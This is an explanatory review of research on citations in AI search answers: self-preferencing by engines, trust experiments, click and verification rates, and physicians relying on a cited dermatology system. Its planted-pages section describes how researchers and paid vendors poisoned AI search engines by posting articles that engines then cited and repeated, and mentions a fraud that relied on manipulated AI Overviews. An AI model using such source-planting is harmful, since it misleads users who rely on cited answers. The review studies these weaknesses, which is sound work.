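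An engine's owner may also have an interest in which sites it cites. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, collected 17,211 citations from ten Chinese and Western engines in March 2026. Doubao, which belongs to ByteDance, gave 25.9% of its citations to ByteDance's own sites, 13.5 times the share those sites received from the other engines. Baidu's Wenxin favoured Baidu's sites to a similar degree. The companies may just have better access to their own pages, but a reader who sees several links to one company's sites has reason to hesitate before counting them as independent sources.

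### Planted pages

Liu and colleagues also tested whether engines would cite pages published in order to be cited. In April 2026, they used ordinary accounts on public websites to post articles about three subjects: a concept they had made up, an opinion on a topic that people already discussed online, and a product that doesn't exist.

Within a week, eight of the ten engines had cited the articles about the invented concept, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity. Only three engines cited the opinion and only three the product, so Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that the other topics mostly failed. In a follow-up test in the same study, however, the researchers invented ten more topics, including foods, places and products, and nine of them were cited, each by three to eight engines.

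An engine that cited a planted page didn't always repeat its contents. The table shows what happened after an engine first cited the articles.

| Subject | Answers that cited the articles | Answers that repeated their distinctive details |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that existing discussion of the opinion topic diluted the effect of their articles. That is plausible, and would mean planted material works best where there is little else to find. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the product was as new to the web as the concept. Questions about what to buy may also bring in pages about rival products, but the experiment couldn't separate these influences.

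One of the tests comes close to pure source stacking. The researchers posted one article about one invented topic, 20 about another, and an intermediate number about each of four others. They put five questions about each topic to all ten engines. The single article received 24 citations and the set of 20 received 128. Since the topics differed, the number of articles may not account for the whole increase. Still, all 128 citations led back to the researchers who had invented the topic, so they provided no evidence for it, and adding more of them would not have changed that.

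After the researchers deleted the first test's articles, some engines kept citing them for the remaining four days of measurement.

Companies already sell this kind of publicity. Liu and colleagues found 13 that offer to make clients more visible in AI answers. They paid one vendor $14 to promote a fictitious research topic, and in less than half an hour it had placed 13 posts on five websites. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated invented details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

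Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man used AI Overviews manipulated with planted material to pass as a professional football player. He and a partner are accused of defrauding dozens of women of $1.3 million. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, but Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, reports that enforcing them is difficult.

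Ana might ask a second engine as a safeguard. This helps if the second engine reads different pages, and most pairs of engines in Liu and colleagues' data shared few of their most cited sites. But Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their ten most cited sites. When eight engines cited the invented concept, their agreement was no better evidence than one of the posts, because all eight had drawn on the same authors.

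## Do citations make readers trust an answer more, and does the number matter?

Links seem to make readers trust an AI answer slightly more, though not in every experiment. There is less evidence that five links increase trust more than one does, and readers often don't react to links that are irrelevant or broken.

An answer's citations can vary in presence (whether there are any links), number, relevance (whether the linked pages are about the subject), and validity (whether the links lead to real, working pages). If Ana's answer about the swimming pool had five working links to gardening advice, its citations would be numerous and valid but irrelevant. Even a relevant page may not support the statement it is cited for.

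### Answers with and without links

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person asked ten questions on any subject. ChatGPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut longer ones to three sentences. They randomly assigned each person to see no links, one link or five, and asked for a trust rating from 1 to 10 after every answer. The links appeared only as numerals, and readers had to hover over one to see its web address.

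Of the 197 people who saw links, 110 saw the top results from an automated Google search for the text of the finished answer. The researchers call these links valid, but ChatGPT hadn't used the pages to write the answer, and the pages didn't necessarily support it. The other 87 saw links picked at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

| Links | Average trust (1 to 10) | Number of ratings |
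|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

The averages for one and five links include both valid and random links. Answers with links scored about 0.4 points higher than answers without links. This difference is less than a fifth of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings vary.

The published analysis finds this gap statistically significant, but it treats the 3,040 ratings as if they came from 3,040 different people. Someone who gives one generous rating will probably give ten. If, for illustration, such personal differences accounted for 30% of the variation in the ratings, the margins of error should be almost twice as wide. The gap between links and no links would probably still be statistically significant, but only narrowly.

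Li and Aral found a smaller effect in a much larger experiment, with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Everyone read the same nine texts, which Google's AI search had written for queries such as "how often do adults need vaccines", but six groups saw them presented differently. One group saw the texts with only a label saying they were AI-generated, another saw them with the same label and reference links, and a third saw them presented as ordinary search results.

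Links raised trust by 0.09 points on the seven-point scale, or 1.5% of the scale's range. The comparable figure in Ding and colleagues' study is 4% to 5%. Links also made people 0.12 points more willing to share the answer with a friend. Li and Aral then reshuffled the group assignments 500 times to see how often chance would produce gaps this large, a check that should also account for each person giving nine ratings. About 3% of the reshuffles produced a trust gap as large as the real one, so links probably had an effect.

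The same check weakened another of their results. Readers trusted the text 0.04 points more when they thought it was an ordinary search result, but chance would produce a gap that large about 27% of the time. They were also 0.14 points more willing to share it, and that difference remained statistically significant. Li and Aral's paper is a preprint, while Ding and colleagues' paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

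In a third experiment, displaying sources made little difference. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, had 394 Americans use a chatbot to research a controversial question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay about it. The chatbot ran on Perplexity's search model. One version hid its sources, and the other four displayed them in different layouts. None of the four layouts by itself significantly changed how credible people found the chatbot. But with only about 80 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as Li and Aral's.

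### One link or five

Ding and colleagues expected five links to earn more trust than one, but the difference was only 0.07 points and could easily be due to chance. They suggest diminishing returns, with a single well-chosen link enough to reassure a reader. But their data can't rule out a benefit from extra links. With the same allowance for generous raters, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.3 points in favour of one link to 0.45 points in favour of five, which would be as large as the effect of having links at all.

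The experiment also didn't test lists as long as those in current products; the typical English answer in *Sources of Truth* had 10 to 12 citations. And a row of five bare numerals is easy to overlook, whereas many products show the names and icons of the sites they cite.

In He and Liu's study, more citations went with significantly higher ratings in only two of the four layouts. When the chatbot displayed its sources in a sidebar beside the text, people who received more citations found it more credible. When it listed them below each answer, people who received more gave higher ratings for confidence and quality. But only three of the 24 results (four layouts and six kinds of rating) were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The researchers also didn't control how many citations people received, which depended on what they asked. The analysis allowed for answer length,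 but people who received more citations may still have received better answers.

The best evidence that people prefer longer lists of sources comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran a website where people could ask two unnamed AI models with web search any question and vote for the answer they preferred. They collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025.

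They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength score and predicts the winner from the difference between two scores, much as chess ratings do. They then added the difference in the number of citations:

Log odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + β × (A's citations − B's citations, rescaled)

They estimated β at 0.209. If two models are equally strong and A leads on citations by one unit of the rescaled measure, A's odds of winning are 1.23 to 1 instead of even, a 55% chance instead of 50%. The coefficient was largest for questions that called for analysis. It was not significant for requests for practical guidance, such as help debugging a program.

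Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. They didn't add links to existing answers, so the answers with more citations may have been better in other ways, such as drawing on more searches or covering more of the question. Those answers may also have been longer. Length had an even larger coefficient than citations, at 0.334, so some of the apparent preference for citations may be a preference for longer answers. Citations clearly weren't decisive, since Perplexity's best reasoning model cited fewer sources than its counterpart without reasoning and won slightly more often.

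The votes don't necessarily conflict with Ding and colleagues' ratings. Someone who sees an answer with three links next to one with eight can easily see the difference. In the rating experiment, each person saw the same number of links on all ten answers, so they couldn't compare answers with more or fewer links.

Direct comparison can produce large shifts in which answer people trust. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 paid online workers to choose the more trustworthy of two answers to the same question, then choose again after seeing extra information about both. For two thirds of the comparisons, this information was a set of supporting passages for the better answer and a notice that the other had no traceable source. For the rest, it described how much of the topic each answer covered. The workers picked the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before they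 saw the information and 165 afterwards. The change was much bigger than in the rating experiments, but the notice amounted to a warning, and six of the workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

Votes also measure preference rather than trust. If Ana is choosing a swimming course for her children, she may prefer an answer with eight links because it gives her more places to look, even if she believes it no more than an answer with three. Ding and colleagues also assigned the number of links at random, so it was unrelated to the quality of the text. In Search Arena, the models determined how many sources to cite, and a voter who liked the better-researched answer would often have chosen the one with more links.

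### Random, irrelevant and broken links

In the abstract of the published version, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues write that links increased trust even when they were random. The evidence for this is weak. In their regression, having links is worth 0.394 points, and having random links instead of valid ones costs 0.268. Subtracting one from the other puts random links only 0.13 points ahead of no links. (Combining the 0.268 with the raw averages gives a lead of about 0.26 instead. The regression also adjusts for age, education and other characteristics, which may explain the discrepancy.)

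The researchers don't report whether answers with random links got significantly higher ratings overall than answers without links. They compared the two only for answers whose random links a participant had checked, and found no significant difference. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without links.

It is also uncertain whether readers trusted answers with random links less than answers with valid ones. The numerals looked identical, so readers could tell the links apart only by revealing the address, which they did for about one linked answer in ten. If readers marked down only those answers, the ratings would have had to fall by almost three points to lower the overall average by 0.27. But answers whose random links were checked scored less than one point below the average for valid links. People who found a bad link might have trusted all the later answers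 less, but Ding and colleagues looked for such a decline and didn't find one. Part of the difference may be chance, since it comes from comparing 87 people with 110.

Li and Aral tested bad links by showing each reader in the reference group some answers with a bad link and some without. For seven of the nine searches, they replaced one link in the answer. Five of the replacements were broken or invalid, and two led to real but irrelevant pages. Trust was 0.02 points lower for answers with a bad link, which was not a significant difference.

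Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid or invented. Their result is narrower, because they replaced only one link per answer and left any others unchanged. A broken link also looks normal until someone clicks it. The estimate for irrelevant links comes from only two searches and is very imprecise, so such links could reduce trust by as much as having links increases it.

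One answer had a bad link that the researchers hadn't planted. When they searched for government policy to fight inflation, Google's answer included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are policies for fighting deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the links still significantly increased readers' trust in this answer, even though the article's title pointed to the mistake.

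Miroyan and colleagues had a language model label the citations in about 800 of their conversations as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Answers with more supporting citations were more likely to win votes (coefficient 0.29), but the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.27). The coefficient for contradicting citations was not significant.

Some of the irrelevant citations were close to relevant, such as a page on a related subject or one that supported slightly less than the answer claimed. A voter could have opened such a page and still thought it fit. Longer answers also tend to contain more claims, and so more citations of every kind, which could have raised both coefficients. Still, the similarity between the coefficients suggests that voters did little to separate good citations from bad ones.

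### Subject, education and prior belief

In Li and Aral's experiment, links significantly increased trust for the searches about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI, but not for the other six, which were about gun control, immigration, taxes, health care, vaccines and climate change. Links may still affect trust on those six topics. With about 800 people in each group, the effect for a single search would have to reach roughly 0.12 points to be significant, so the experiment would usually miss an effect of 0.09. A separate test does suggest that the effect of links varies somewhat between topics.

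Links raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, more among people outside the technology industry than among those in it, and more among Democrats than among Republicans. In each case, the group that responded less to links already trusted AI answers more, so there may have been less room for links to raise its trust. How often people used AI made no significant difference to the effect of links.

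*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) examines what happens when an answer contradicts the reader's politics. The researchers had ChatGPT-4o answer questions on six divisive subjects, including abortion and gun laws, as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, with three citations or none. They showed screenshots of the answers to self-described liberals and conservatives, and analysed ratings from 66 of them.

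Citations had no significant effect on trust, whether or not the answer matched the reader's politics, but the match itself had a large effect. On seven-point scales, readers rated the chatbot's performance 0.55 points higher and its morality 0.97 points higher when an answer confirmed their views than when it challenged them. Moderate answers did about as well as confirming ones. The sample of 66 people was too small to detect an effect of 0.09 points, so this result is compatible with Li and Aral's. It does suggest that readers' existing opinions matter far more than links on divisive questions.

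Participants' existing opinions may also have affected their ratings in Ding and colleagues' study. They trusted answers to political questions 0.31 points more than answers to other questions, a difference almost as large as the effect of links. The researchers suggest that people often phrased political questions to fit what they already believed, and so received answers they liked.

One participant in Łajewska and Balog's study wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". On a factual question, another participant preferred the answer with quoted sources because nobody could verify the numbers in the other answer.

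### Why links might increase trust

One explanation from Ding and colleagues is social proof, the tendency to take other people's endorsement as a sign that something is right. A link suggests that someone other than the search engine endorses the answer. Li and Aral tested a more direct form of social proof by adding a line that said what percentage of users had found such information helpful, using a random number. Readers trusted answers 0.21 points less when the percentage was between 5 and 35 than when it was between 65 and 95, so they do respond to apparent endorsement by strangers. If links worked the same way, five should earn more trust than one, but no experiment has clearly shown that so far.

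Readers may also use links as a shortcut, since they can see them at a glance but need time and knowledge to judge whether an answer is accurate. People who are used to finding references in carefully researched texts may come to trust whatever has them. This would explain why a broken link reduced trust so little in Li and Aral's experiment, and why one link might increase trust as much as five. Łajewska and Balog's participants seem to have used other shortcuts. They often chose the worse answer because it was clearer or gave specific examples, even when those examples weren't accurate.

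Another possibility is that links reassure readers by letting them check an answer, even if they never do. Ding and colleagues base this idea on the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone involves monitoring them less. On this account, actually checking the links would be a sign of doubt. Participants did give lower ratings to answers whose links they checked, but the checking itself may have caused their doubt.

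These explanations overlap, and none of the experiments was designed to separate them. An experiment could separate social proof from ease of checking by testing an unlinked list of respected publishers against links that don't show where they lead. Ding and colleagues' numerals were close to the second kind, which is easy to check but provides little social proof, and they still seem to have increased trust. That counts slightly in favour of a shortcut or the possibility of checking, although readers could have assumed that the numerals led to respectable sites.

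Some signals about evidence make readers trust an answer less. Li and Aral showed one group text with coloured highlighting and no links. They told readers that green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and that orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting reduced trust by 0.16 points compared with plain text. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence.

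Their figures don't quite support that conclusion. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange highlighting than for answers with both orange and green. If each version made up about half of the answers, the orange-only version accounted for nearly all of the fall in trust, and the two-colour version had almost no effect. In the two-colour answers, green may have increased trust by about as much as orange reduced it. No reader saw an answer with only green highlighting, so the experiment didn't test what a signal of high confidence does on its own.

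## How often do readers check the sources?

Readers rarely click on the sources of an AI answer. In one month of real Google searches, they clicked a source on about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. Many more people check answers in ways that click counts don't measure, such as searching for the same fact elsewhere or asking the AI whether it is sure.

### What counts as checking

Studies of checking record different things, so their percentages aren't comparable.

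| What researchers record | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A hover over a link | The reader's pointer revealed the address or a preview | Whether the reader meant to look, or went on to the page |
| A click on a link | The reader opened the page | Whether the reader found the relevant passage, or just wanted to read more |
| Time spent on an answer | How long the reader stayed | Whether the reader was checking, reading slowly or making tea |
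| A follow-up question to the AI | The reader questioned the answer openly | Anything the reader did outside the conversation |
| A search elsewhere | The reader looked at other pages | What the reader concluded from them |

If Ana doubts the Easter Monday opening time and phones the pool, she checks the answer better than she could by clicking a source, but none of these five measures would record the call. Li and Aral found that more trusting readers spent less time evaluating AI search results, but time is probably the vaguest of the measures, so this finding doesn't show how much those readers checked.

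### A month of Google searches

The 1% comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), published that August but based on browsing data from March 2025. Researchers at Pew Research Center had 900 US adults install tracking software on their own devices and recorded 91,121 visits to Google search pages. On 10 and 11 April 2025, they collected the same result pages again to check for AI Overviews, and found them for about 18% of the searches.

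| What people did next | With an overview | Without an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% figure is probably a little too low. The researchers counted only the first three cited links, the most a desktop browser showed before the reader clicked "Show all". They also took those links from April copies of the pages, and Xu and colleagues found that an overview's links rarely stay the same. If a reader clicked in March on a source that had dropped out by April, the researchers counted the click in another category. Even if the true rate were several times higher, though, most visits would end without a click on a source.

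"Ended their browsing session" means only that the person left the browser for at least five seconds, so someone who switched to a maps app to find the pool would count.

Overviews appear more often for questions, and people who ask questions may want only a quick fact, which could explain some of the gap between 8% and 15%. To separate this from the effect of overviews, Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. They estimated that an overview still roughly halved the odds of a click on a search result. With an overview, the odds that a session ended were about 1.6 times as high for ordinary queries and about 1.2 times as high for queries that began with a question word.

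*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) also cites two randomized experiments in which overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. One of them, by Agarwal and Sen, followed 1,000 users for two weeks, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). Xu and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches without any click by 33%. Users reported being no more satisfied than before.

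Overviews reduce clicks, but they don't necessarily reduce checking by the same amount. Without an overview, people mostly click on a result to find the answer. If Ana opens the council's page to look up the opening hours, she isn't checking a claim she has already read. When an overview gives her the hours, she loses an occasion to see the timetable and its date for herself.

### Hovers and clicks in experiments

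Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine AI systems and evaluate their accuracy, with no instructions about references. Even though the students were judging accuracy, their hover and click rates on references stayed below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovers and 12% for clicks. Average satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had scored poorly.

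Twelve students are too few to rank the systems. The study recorded only cursor activity, so it missed cases where a student read a site's name beside a sentence and decided that it looked respectable. Some of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, were also easy to judge without help.

In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, people asked ChatGPT-4 their own questions, and the researchers counted hovering over a citation number to see the web address as a check. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links, or 9.77%. Of the 197 people who saw links, 83 checked at least once. The rate didn't fall over the ten questions, and it was no higher for factual, political or complex questions than for others. The researchers didn't record whether anyone opened a page, so 9.77% is a generous estimate of how often people checked the sources.

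### Looking elsewhere

In *The Decision to Verify* (May 2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne recorded a much broader range of checking. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer that included working links, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or visit any other website. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

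On a typical question, about 55% of participants visited at least one page that wasn't an AI tool. Most participants were consistent, with 82 doing so for all six questions and 63 for none. Only 54 checked some answers and not others. Afterwards, 115 of the 199 said they checked only under certain conditions, so either those conditions were nearly always met or people are less selective than they think.

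Links from the chatbot made up 1% of the non-AI pages visited, or roughly 20 visits across 1,194 answers, based on the published averages. These people did check the answers, but they started new searches and rarely used the citations. Counting only clicks on the citations would have suggested that almost nobody checked anything.

The setting probably encouraged checking. Participants earned a small reward for accuracy, had a search button and knew that the extension was recording them. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned about the extension. The researchers also excluded anyone who had agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. This was sensible quality control, but it removed some of the people least likely to check. The button's search page also counted as a visit, so a participant could count as having checked without opening any result.

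Participants who visited more non-AI pages weren't more accurate. This may be due as much to the questions as to searching itself, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict. For example, they treated Colombia as the correct answer to a question about plant diversity, but Wikipedia ranked Venezuela higher. The extension recorded which pages people opened but not what they read there.

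### Does doubt lead to checking, or checking to doubt?

But checking the links could also have caused the doubt. Of the 197 people who saw links, 87 saw random ones, so hovering would usually have revealed an address unrelated to the question, which was a good reason to rate the answer lower. Participants rated each answer once, after they had had the chance to hover, so a low rating could reflect doubt that came before the check or doubt that resulted from it.

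Readers hovered over random links less often than valid ones, although they couldn't tell them apart beforehand, which suggests that some readers noticed the bad links. People who found one irrelevant address may not have bothered with the next. But trust in later answers didn't drop after a check, which is odd if the checks were exposing a faulty system. A clear test would compare checked and unchecked answers using only those with valid links. If the checked answers still got lower ratings, doubt would be a likelier cause than bad links. The published analysis pools both kinds of link, so the question remains open. Asking for a rating before and after each check would settle it more directly.

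Yazan and colleagues have a similar problem. Trust in chatbots was by far the best predictor of not visiting other websites, and they treat it as an attitude that people brought with them. But they measured it after the task, when anyone who had checked all six answers had probably found several mistakes. Trust probably reduced checking, and checking probably also reduced trust. The participants' comments fit both explanations. One wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it", which sounds like a habit formed well before the experiment. Another distrusted chatbots because they had been "mostly wrong", which could easily be something they learned during the experiment.

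### Questioning the AI

Some readers check an answer by replying to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, November 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to an AI answer. The conversations came from two public collections, one of chats that people had shared online and one of chats recorded with the consent of ChatGPT users. A language model sorted the replies, and 368,644 qualified because they responded to a claim or recommendation that somebody could check.

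Of these, 28.7% checked the answer ("What is your source?" or "Are you sure?") or challenged it by saying it was wrong or offering a correction. The other 71.3% continued without visible doubt. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers they responded to. Such conversations were more common for technical help (14.0%) than for writing (5.2%).

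The 28.7% excludes everyone who read an answer and left without replying, so comparing it with the browsing study's 1% doesn't show that people question chatbots far more than they check search summaries. The records also don't include clicks or searches elsewhere, so a user who verified an answer privately and then continued the conversation counts as accepting it. The labels are fairly accurate. A person who reviewed samples of them agreed with 89% of the checks and 92% of the challenges, but nobody measured how many the model missed. Asking "Are you sure?" is also a weak check, since the reply comes from the system that made the claim.

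Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of the answers appealed to an authority, with phrases such as "research suggests" or "experts recommend", but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. The program that detected these appeals was correct about two thirds of the time in a small sample, which would reduce the 31.9% to about 21%, still some 16 times the share with an address.

The 1.33% doesn't measure how many answers showed users a link, because saved conversations often leave out the source panels and buttons that were on the screen. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's answers in these records contain a web address, even though the product is built around citations. The figures do show that many answers sound sourced only because of their wording, which gives readers nothing to open.

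When an answer contained a web address, users were about 1.7 times as likely to check it and 1.9 times as likely to challenge it, rather than go along with it, as when it had no address. A link may give people something specific to dispute, but it is at least as likely that users who were already sceptical had asked for a source, received one and kept asking questions. The association was much weaker in the collection of shared chats.

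### Do longer lists get more checks?

In the only direct comparison, by Ding and colleagues, 24 of 96 people (25%) checked a source at least once when each answer had one link, compared with 59 of 101 (58%) when each had five. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the extra links led more people to check.

Part of the reason may simply be that five numerals take up more room than one, so a pointer moving down the page is more likely to pass over them. Five links also give a curious reader more chances to check a source. If people had been as likely to hover over each of the five links, independently, as over the single link, about 76% would have hovered over at least one, compared with the 58% who did. That calculation is crude, because some people never hover over any links. But it suggests that each link got less attention in a row of five, even though the answer as a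 whole got more.

The four engines that Allaham and Diakopoulos tested averaged between about 7 and 15 sources per answer. No experiment has compared how often readers check lists of those lengths, but the gain probably shrinks as lists grow, because opening fifteen pages takes a long time and the reader has no obvious place to start. Products also tend to hide long lists. Google's overviews showed at most three sources on a desktop in 2025, and on a phone they might show none until the reader tapped "Show more".

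If the pattern holds, I think a longer list makes readers more likely to open at least one source but less likely to open them all. Ana sees all the cited evidence when she opens an answer's only link, but if she opens one of twelve and it is fine, she may well trust the other eleven without checking them.

### Wikipedia readers and researchers

Wikipedia readers rarely check sources either. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, 2020) logged readers' use of references on English Wikipedia for a month. Readers clicked on a reference about once in 300 page views (0.29%), or 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on phones. The 1% rate for AI Overviews is rather high by comparison, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because many people open a Wikipedia article to read around a subject, and an overview's links sit beside a few sentences instead of at the foot of a long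 page.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, who have more reason than most to read what they cite, and received 94 valid responses. Of these respondents, 39 (41.5%) admitted to copying ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools for research, 13 (17.3%) had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 23 (76.7%) didn't check references thoroughly.

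These samples are small. With 30 reviewers, the true share could be from about 58% to 90%. The researchers recruited respondents through social media and email, so people with strong feelings about fake references may have been more likely to respond. Respondents may also have understated their bad habits, and the survey's figures on diligence and carelessness are hard to reconcile, which Xu, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge.

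The same team also found signs of unchecked copying in published work. Sixteen papers at major conferences cite one machine-learning paper under the same wrong title, which the team traced to a website's "cite" button. The shared error is good evidence that authors don't check their reference entries, but weaker evidence that they haven't read the paper, because someone who had read it closely could still have used the button. The team also cites an older estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors copy a substantial fraction of citations from other papers' reference lists without ever consulting the original.

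Readers also leave most human-written references unchecked, and writers sometimes cite papers they haven't read. But an author who does this has their name on the claim and can be embarrassed if it's wrong, which gives them a stake in its accuracy that an answer engine doesn't have.

### When not clicking is sensible

Most searches don't matter much. If Ana wants to know who won a football match, a wrong answer would do her almost no harm, and opening a page to confirm the result would be more trouble than an error is likely to cause. A low click rate across all searches could therefore mean that people are sensibly saving their effort for the answers that matter.

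Wikipedia readers clicked on references more often on short and low-quality pages, which suggests that they mostly use references to find what the article lacks. In Biswas and Lin's data, users also scrutinized answers more in technical conversations than in writing conversations, perhaps because they find out quickly when a suggested fix doesn't work.

It makes sense for readers to check more when the stakes are higher or the answer is more doubtful, but there is only limited evidence that they do. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants visited other websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But how often they did so depended far more on the participant than on the question. They were also no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, though they couldn't be expected to know beforehand which answers were wrong.

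None of these studies varied the stakes. A mistake cost participants in Yazan and colleagues' study at most ten pence, and the browsing study didn't separate searches about drug doses from searches about films. Nobody yet knows whether the roughly 1% of visits that end in a click on a source are the ones where checking was worthwhile.

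## Do citations help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones?

Links seem to help readers reject a wrong answer when the linked pages contain the right one. Readers may find a wrong answer harder to reject when a linked page appears to support it.

### Two rates

Trusting an answer engine more helps readers when it is right but harms them when the answers are wrong, so trust ratings can't show whether links are useful. Ding and colleagues found that links raised trust, but they didn't measure whether people relied more on right answers than on wrong ones.

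To find out, researchers can have people answer a question alone, show them an AI's answer and let them change their own. The advice can make a difference in two situations. Someone who was wrong may adopt correct advice, and someone who was right may give up a correct answer because the advice is wrong. Chanda and colleagues use a pair of rates from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, one for each situation:

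Relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to the correct advice ÷ cases where the reader was wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ cases where the reader was right and the advice was wrong

We can call them adoption and resistance for short. Suppose Ana guesses whether each of 100 pools, libraries and museums opens on Easter Monday. She then reads an AI search engine's answers, 80 of which are right, and may change any of her guesses.

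| Ana's guess | Engine's answer | Cases | What Ana does | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Stays right | – |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Adopts the engine's answer in 15 | Adoption 75% |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her own answer in 6 | Resistance 60% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Stays wrong | – |

Ana started with 70 correct answers and now has 81. Suppose the engine adds links that make all of its answers more convincing. She now adopts its correct advice in 18 of the 20 cases, but keeps her own correct answer in only 3 of the 10 cases where the engine is wrong. She still has 81 correct answers, although she trusts the engine more. If the links were convincing mainly on the right answers, she might adopt 18 and keep 8, for a total of 86.

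A reader who copies every answer adopts 100% of the correct ones but resists none of the wrong ones, and a reader who ignores every answer does the reverse. Links therefore help readers tell correct answers from wrong ones only if they raise one of these rates without lowering the other too much.

The rates also don't show how a reader reached a decision. Ana may keep a correct answer because she found the council's notice or because she never changes her mind. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this objection to measures based only on outcomes in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people working with a chatbot that gave some false information. Some of those who relied on it most hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the false information.

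Giving people more information alongside an AI's advice can improve their decisions on average while making them worse at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment, without citations, in which some participants saw only an AI's overall advice and others also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. Those who saw the extra material followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, compared with 43.8%). Their share of appropriate decisions was still higher (66.9%, compared with 61.8%) because the AI was right three times out of four. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have made decisions worse overall.

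### Forty-six physicians

Chanda and colleagues measured both rates among physicians who used CORA, their experimental system for dermatology questions. The 46 participants came from 21 countries. Three were still in residency, and 20 had at least ten years of post-residency experience. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions before and after seeing CORA's answers, which gave 736 pairs of decisions.

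For each question, physicians first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. The researchers highlighted relevant sentences in the passages but hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so that a famous title wouldn't affect the ratings. The invitations didn't mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong, and the physicians never learned which of its answers were right.

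Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

The physicians distinguished between good and bad advice to some extent. They adopted CORA's correct advice in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong (64.3%), and gave up their own correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong (35.4%).

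That second group accounts for 17 of the 23 lost answers. By subtraction, the other six came from physicians who had chosen the same correct answer as CORA and then switched to a wrong one. Those six are hard to attribute to the advice.

Nobody reconsidered their answers without CORA, so Chanda and colleagues caution that some of the improvement could have come from simply taking a second look. Their counts suggest that this contributed little. All 110 corrections happened when CORA was right. In the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong, no physician found the correct answer on the second attempt. (Those questions were probably harder than average, and CORA's wrong answer may have got in the way.)

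The counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians would have gotten more answers right by copying it every time than by judging when to follow it, though they couldn't have known that in advance.

### When a citation seemed to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues then split the cases according to whether the physician had judged at least one cited passage to support CORA's answer.

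| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
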